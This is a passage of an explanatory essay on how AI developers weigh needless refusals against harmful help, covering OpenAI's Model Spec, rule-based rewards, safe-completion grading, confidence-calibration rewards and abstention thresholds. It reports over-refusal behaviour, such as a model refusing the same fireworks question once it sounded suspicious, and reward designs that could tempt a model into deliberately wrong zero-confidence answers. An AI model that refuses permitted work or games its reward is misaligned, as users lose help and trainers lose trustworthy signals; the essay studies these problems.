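A developer could state the cost ratio in its public rules, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) directed models to follow instructions except in categories that call for refusal or a safe partial answer. It also listed expressing uncertainty as one way to reduce the impact of a model's errors.

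In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* reorganized the rules around five values, including minimizing harm and being faithful to human intent. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimizing harm means respecting firm boundaries and accounting for foreseeable consequences, and honesty includes being truthful about uncertainty.

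Under the new rules, excessive caution has a downside. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes their warning that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants undermines that person's agency, "risking paternalism or worse". The model may point out that a user could regret sending an angry email, but the decision remains the user's, and a needless refusal would take it away.

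Mowshowitz observes that the five values often conflict, and naming them doesn't set a ratio for trading one against another. Worked examples could help, but he complains that many of the new ones have overdetermined answers. Laidlaw and Russell showed that only cases near a threshold reveal where it lies, so an obviously acceptable or obviously dangerous example is consistent with a ratio of either 4 or 19. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models instead emphasizes character and virtue over rules, according to Mowshowitz. A general virtue doesn't determine the ratio either, so in practice whoever builds the grader sets it.

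### Rules that charge for needless refusals

OpenAI's rule-based rewards were an early attempt to specify the penalty in detail. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) wanted to avoid the side effects of giving raters vague instructions. In one of their experiments, some raters had ranked answers about self-harm higher if they gave the number of an American suicide hotline, which wouldn't have helped users elsewhere. Vague instructions can also lead raters to teach a model to be overcautious or judgmental.

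The method breaks a policy into simple statements about an answer, such as "contains a short apology", "expresses an inability to comply" or "criticizes the user". A language model estimates the probability that each statement is true. The reward is then

score from a helpfulness reward model + sum of (weight × estimated probability).

Under the rules, the best response to a request that deserves a refusal is to apologize briefly and decline without judging the user. Declining a harmless request is unacceptable and lowers the reward. The training prompts deliberately included borderline cases, such as a request to classify harmful text rather than write it.

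Mu and colleagues report that training with rules gave comparable safety to training on human feedback, with far fewer refusals of safe prompts. Their summary measure, F1, is the harmonic mean of safety and usefulness. It was 97.1 with the rules, 91.7 with human feedback and 95.8 for a model trained only to be helpful. For example, a model that never gave unsafe answers would score 91.7 if it handled about 85% of safe requests properly, and 97.1 if it handled about 94%.

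However, F1 also weights safety against usefulness in its own way, treating a shortfall in safety as no worse than an equal shortfall in usefulness, whatever the harm involved. The helpful-only model's score of 95.8 shows how lenient this can be.

The correction also depends on a capable grader. Mu and colleagues found that the largest model they tried judged the individual statements correctly 94% of the time, and the smallest 44%. They also fitted the weights to rankings of answers to the same prompt. As with raters' choices, none of these rankings includes both a needless refusal and harmful help, so the fitting still sets the ratio between those two errors only indirectly.

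### Grading the content instead of the refusal

Rule-based rewards still sort requests into those to refuse and those to answer. This works poorly for dual-use requests, which have both innocent and dangerous purposes. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) give the example of a technical question about igniting a small firework charge from a distance. OpenAI's o3, trained to refuse dangerous requests, answered it in full. When the wording sounded slightly more suspicious, o3 refused to give the same information.

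Their alternative, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, grades what the answer contains. One grader scores its safety, s, from 0 for a severe violation to 1 for full compliance with the policy. Another scores its helpfulness, h, also from 0 to 1. The reward is

h × s.

An answer can earn helpfulness points by doing what the user asked or by explaining a refusal and offering safe alternatives. A bare "I can't help with that" scores near zero for helpfulness, so it earns almost nothing even though it is perfectly safe.

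This formula contains a penalty ratio, though nobody sets it directly. Suppose a full answer has a helpfulness of 1 and a probability q of being a severe violation. Its expected reward is 1 − q. A safe partial answer with helpfulness h earns h, so the full answer is better only when q is below 1 − h. The equivalent penalty ratio is h/(1 − h):

| Helpfulness of the safe partial answer | Full answer is better if the chance of a violation is below | Equivalent penalty ratio |
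|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 80% | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 1 |
| 0.8 | 20% | 4 |
| 0.95 | 5% | 19 |

The model should therefore be most cautious where a partial answer is nearly as good as a full one, which seems sensible. But where no good partial answer exists, the formula allows large risks. Once the safety score has reached zero, the formula also treats a minor crime and a biological weapon the same.

Yuan and colleagues tested the method by training two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. They used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT conversations. The new method made answers to dual-use prompts safer and kept safety about the same elsewhere, except for a small decline on malicious prompts about crime. Among safe answers, helpfulness rose slightly for harmless and dual-use prompts and by more than a point on a 1-to-4 scale for malicious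 ones.

Human reviewers, who didn't see OpenAI's policy, compared answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behavior. They rated 90% of the new model's answers safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the new model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. The share of clearly unsafe answers fell by a third. Reviewers also preferred the new model when asked which answer better balanced helping and avoiding harm. That question is close to the test of warranted caution, although the reviewers were neither the users nor the potential victims.

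Much of the large gain on malicious prompts could come from better refusals, because a bare refusal scores 1 on the helpfulness scale and general safety advice scores 2. The gain on harmless prompts, where over-refusal would appear, was small. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the method improves how a model declines than that it reduces over-refusal.

A separate comparison of o3 and GPT-5 shows larger safety gains, of 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. On prompts related to biological threats, 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers carried moderate or high risk, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's. The models differ in many other ways, so training on safe completions may explain only part of the change.

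The new method is less helpful to someone planning a lawful fireworks display. GPT-5 declined to give the figures that o3 had supplied and instead offered safety standards and a checklist for suppliers. Whether that is excessive depends on how much worse it is to help someone who means harm than to withhold the figures from someone who doesn't, and on how many people with such questions mean harm. But GPT-5 disclosed what it was leaving out, unlike the partially compliant responses in Zheng and colleagues' study.

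A model can refuse more helpfully without refusing less often. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes growing interest in safe, informative answers, but its method deliberately doesn't change which requests the model refuses. It makes the refusals more constructive by adjusting the model's internal activity while the model writes. A chemistry student refused in error would still get no answer, though the explanation would be kinder.

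Vague answers need a separate penalty. A helpfulness grader can give a lower reward to an answer that commits to nothing, but only if the grader isn't biased toward vagueness. Bharadwaj and colleagues reduced this bias with extra training pairs. Counting phrases such as "might be" is simpler, but it penalizes honest doubt as well as empty hedging. For example, a model that is 60% sure of each of 100 answers should express the same doubt about all of them, including the 60 or so that turn out to be right. If a grader were shown only those right answers, the doubt would look unnecessary.

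### Rewarding an honest confidence report

A grader can avoid this problem by asking for a number. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to reason about a question, answer it and state its confidence q in the answer. Their reward combines correctness with the Brier score:

reward = y − (q − y)²,

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer with 90% confidence earns 0.99, and a wrong one with the same confidence loses 0.81. If the answer's true chance of being right is p, the expected reward is

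p² − (q − p)².

Reporting confidence honestly (q = p) maximizes this, because the last term disappears, leaving p². A more accurate answer therefore always gets a higher reward. This removes the incentive to give deliberately wrong answers with zero confidence, as does Che and colleagues' reward for right answers.

Not every proper scoring rule passes this check. With a logarithmic score in place of the Brier score, an honest answer with a 30% chance of being right would have an expected reward of −0.31, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would earn 0. Damani and colleagues therefore require the scoring rule to be bounded.

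They trained Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from different passages. To create uncertainty, they removed one or both of the relevant passages from two thirds of the questions. The table compares the results with those of ordinary training, which rewards only correctness. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of right answers. The last two columns show averages over six other datasets.

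| Training | Right, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Right, other datasets | Calibration error, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, with a separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Correctness and confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

After ordinary training, the model got 63% of HotpotQA questions right with a calibration error of 0.37, about what near-certainty on every answer would produce. Its stated confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.50. The confidence reward raised the AUROC to 0.69 and also improved calibration.

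The reward improved calibration more than the extra reasoning about uncertainty did. When Damani and colleagues prompted the ordinary model to analyze its uncertainty, its calibration error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The confidence-trained model's error was just 0.09 even when they told it to skip that analysis.

This correction suits a model whose estimates are wrong, like the underconfident model B. It wouldn't help the calibrated model A, whose caution comes from a penalty ratio of 3. Even with a confidence report, someone still has to choose the threshold for answering.

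Calibration on unfamiliar questions remained poor in absolute terms. With an average error of 0.21, answers given with 80% confidence could easily be right only 60% of the time. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers. The analysis increased the average output length to 249 tokens, compared with 92 for the ordinary model. Skipping the analysis reduced the average to 113.

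Other additions can have less obvious drawbacks. In a version trained on mathematics, a short round of fine-tuning on written analyses lowered calibration error on other subjects from 0.25 to 0.18. It also lowered accuracy on those subjects from 50.9% to 43.8%, perhaps because the model lost some of what it had learned.

### Training one model for many thresholds

A model could instead learn to apply whatever threshold the prompt states. Earlier attempts to train this mostly failed. Mohamadi and colleagues found that models responded little to the stated penalty and argued that one model may lack the capacity to handle every level of risk. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) attributes the failure of one such method to the training algorithm.

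That method used GRPO, which divides by the spread of rewards and so can cancel the effect of the penalty's size. This happens in any group with only two different rewards, not just in groups with a lone answer. If half the outputs are right and half are wrong, the advantages are +1 and −1 whether a wrong answer loses 1 point or 9. Groups that contained right answers, wrong answers and abstentions could preserve the difference between penalties, but they were rare and became rarer during training.

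He and colleagues removed the division. Without it, a few large penalties can dominate training, because the penalty at a threshold p is p/(1 − p), which reaches 99 points at 99%. They therefore multiplied every reward by (1 − p)^b. With b at 0 the rewards are unchanged, and with b at 1 a right answer earns 1 − p and a wrong one loses p. The answer threshold is the same in either case. They raised b steadily from 0 to 1 during training, so the differences between thresholds were large at first and the updates more stable later.

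The team trained Qwen3 4B on 30,000 mathematics and HotpotQA questions, with thresholds of up to 90%, and tested it on eight benchmarks. As the stated threshold rose from 10% to 90%, abstentions rose from about 19% to 49% of questions, and accuracy on the answered questions rose from about 68% to 81%. The older method's results hardly changed with the threshold. When He and colleagues restored the division, their model also stopped responding to the threshold, which is good evidence for their explanation. Fixing b at 1 had the same effect, while fixing it at 0 made abstention rates swing wildly.

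Accuracy of 81% still falls short of a 90% target, and results for obscure facts were much worse than this average. On a revised version of SimpleQA, both the 4B model and a 30B version scored lower than they would have by always abstaining. The training teaches a model to use its estimate of what it knows, but it can't make that estimate good if the model lacks a good one to begin with.

He and colleagues also compared their method with Damani and colleagues', to which they added an outside rule that withheld answers whose stated confidence was below the threshold. Across all the questions, the confidence reports earned a slightly higher average score with the 4B model (0.235 against 0.214), and the stated thresholds did better with the 30B model (0.261 against 0.236). The two approaches therefore differ partly in convenience. Confidence reports need the outside rule, and stated thresholds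 allow finer control because the confidence-trained model reported only multiples of 10%.

In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) had less success training a model to follow thresholds. They trained Qwen3 14B in four ways, three times each, on 504 factual questions with thresholds of 60%, 75% and 90%, then tested it at 65% and 85%. One pair of runs used identical prompts, but the reward followed the stated threshold in one run and always assumed 75% in the other. If the changing reward had taught the model to use the threshold, the model trained with that reward should have responded more strongly to the threshold.

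When the threshold rose from 65% to 85%, coverage on TriviaQA fell by similar amounts under both rewards, 2.0 percentage points with the changing reward and 2.2 points with the fixed one. The changing reward produced a slightly higher average score, but the difference could be chance, and the fixed reward scored higher in one of the three repetitions.

These results are consistent with He and colleagues'. Terven and colleagues also left out the division by the spread of rewards, so removing it isn't enough on its own. Their reward is equivalent to fixing b at 1, where He and colleagues' model also failed to separate thresholds. Terven and colleagues also trained on far fewer questions. A direct test would repeat their experiment with a varying b and more data.

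Even if a model trained by He and colleagues' method learns to follow the threshold, it may not do so reliably in use. Moon's fine-tuned OLMo 3 followed several thresholds but stopped when the prompt asked for a short reply. Developers should check that their model still responds to the threshold when the rest of the prompt changes.

### Applying the cost after training

The remaining option is to keep the model's probability estimate and decide how to act on it when the model is in use. If a model estimates a 10% chance that a request is harmful, a service for children with a cost ratio of 19 can refuse it, and a tool for professional chemists with a ratio of 4 can answer it. Both can use the same model. Che and colleagues' repair and Moon's external threshold both apply this idea to factual answers.

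Terven and colleagues show what each part of such a system contributes. The original Qwen3 14B gave a usable answer to 1,784 of the 2,000 TriviaQA questions, and a separate step estimated whether each of these answers was right. The system released an answer only if this probability exceeded the threshold. The researchers tried three estimates: the model's own probability that its answer was true, the same probability after calibration on 500 questions, and a calibrated estimate from a trained selector. The selector was a copy of the model with a small set of added parameters, which learned from 8,000 answers to predict correctness. These are the TriviaQA results, averaged over thresholds of 65% and 85%:

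| How the system decides | Coverage | Wrong, of those answered | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model follows the threshold in the prompt | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 |
| Model's own probability | 71.0% | 35.7% | −0.075 |
| Model's probability, calibrated | 20.2% | 23.0% | 0.024 |
| Trained selector, calibrated | 30.9% | 14.5% | 0.042 |

Calibration made the overconfident model much more cautious and turned a losing score into a winning one. But it didn't change the ranking of answers, so it couldn't help the system accept more right answers without also accepting more wrong ones. The selector was better at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.852 compared with 0.779, so it answered about 50% more questions and made fewer mistakes.

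The selector also had more training data, so Terven and colleagues ran a control that used the same 8,000 labeled answers only to readjust the model's original probability. Coverage stayed at 20.1% and the error rate at 23.0%. The extra labels helped only a system that could learn new signs of a right answer.

Training the selector also took little time. Its three runs took 1.9 hours in total, compared with 23.7 hours for the 12 reinforcement learning runs. But the system has to generate and score every answer, including those it withholds.

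The gains carried over poorly to Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, where the selector scored −0.012. That was better than the calibrated original, at −0.031, but worse than abstaining on everything. The selector still ranked the answers fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.787, so calibration on TriviaQA was probably part of the problem. Strict grading also lowered the score. The researchers reviewed 150 outputs and found that the automatic grader had marked 40 acceptable answers wrong because they didn't match the reference wording. With those corrections, the selector's score rose to −0.004, too close to zero to tell whether answering was better than abstaining.

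Refusals are harder to handle this way. A developer can check a factual answer against a reference, but rarely learns what a user did with an answer about toxic chemicals. The developer therefore has no reliable record for calibrating an estimated 10% chance of harm. Grading the content of the answer, as Yuan and colleagues do, makes the estimate easier to check, because a reviewer can judge whether it contains dangerous detail without knowing who asked.

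Setting the threshold outside the model also makes someone decide openly how heavily to weigh errors. Users can reasonably decide how much a wrong date would matter to them, and a historian may want a higher threshold than someone playing a quiz. Users shouldn't have the same freedom over harmful help, because it may hurt other people. OpenAI's division of authority, as Newsroom America summarizes it, allows for this difference. The company sets the outer boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both.
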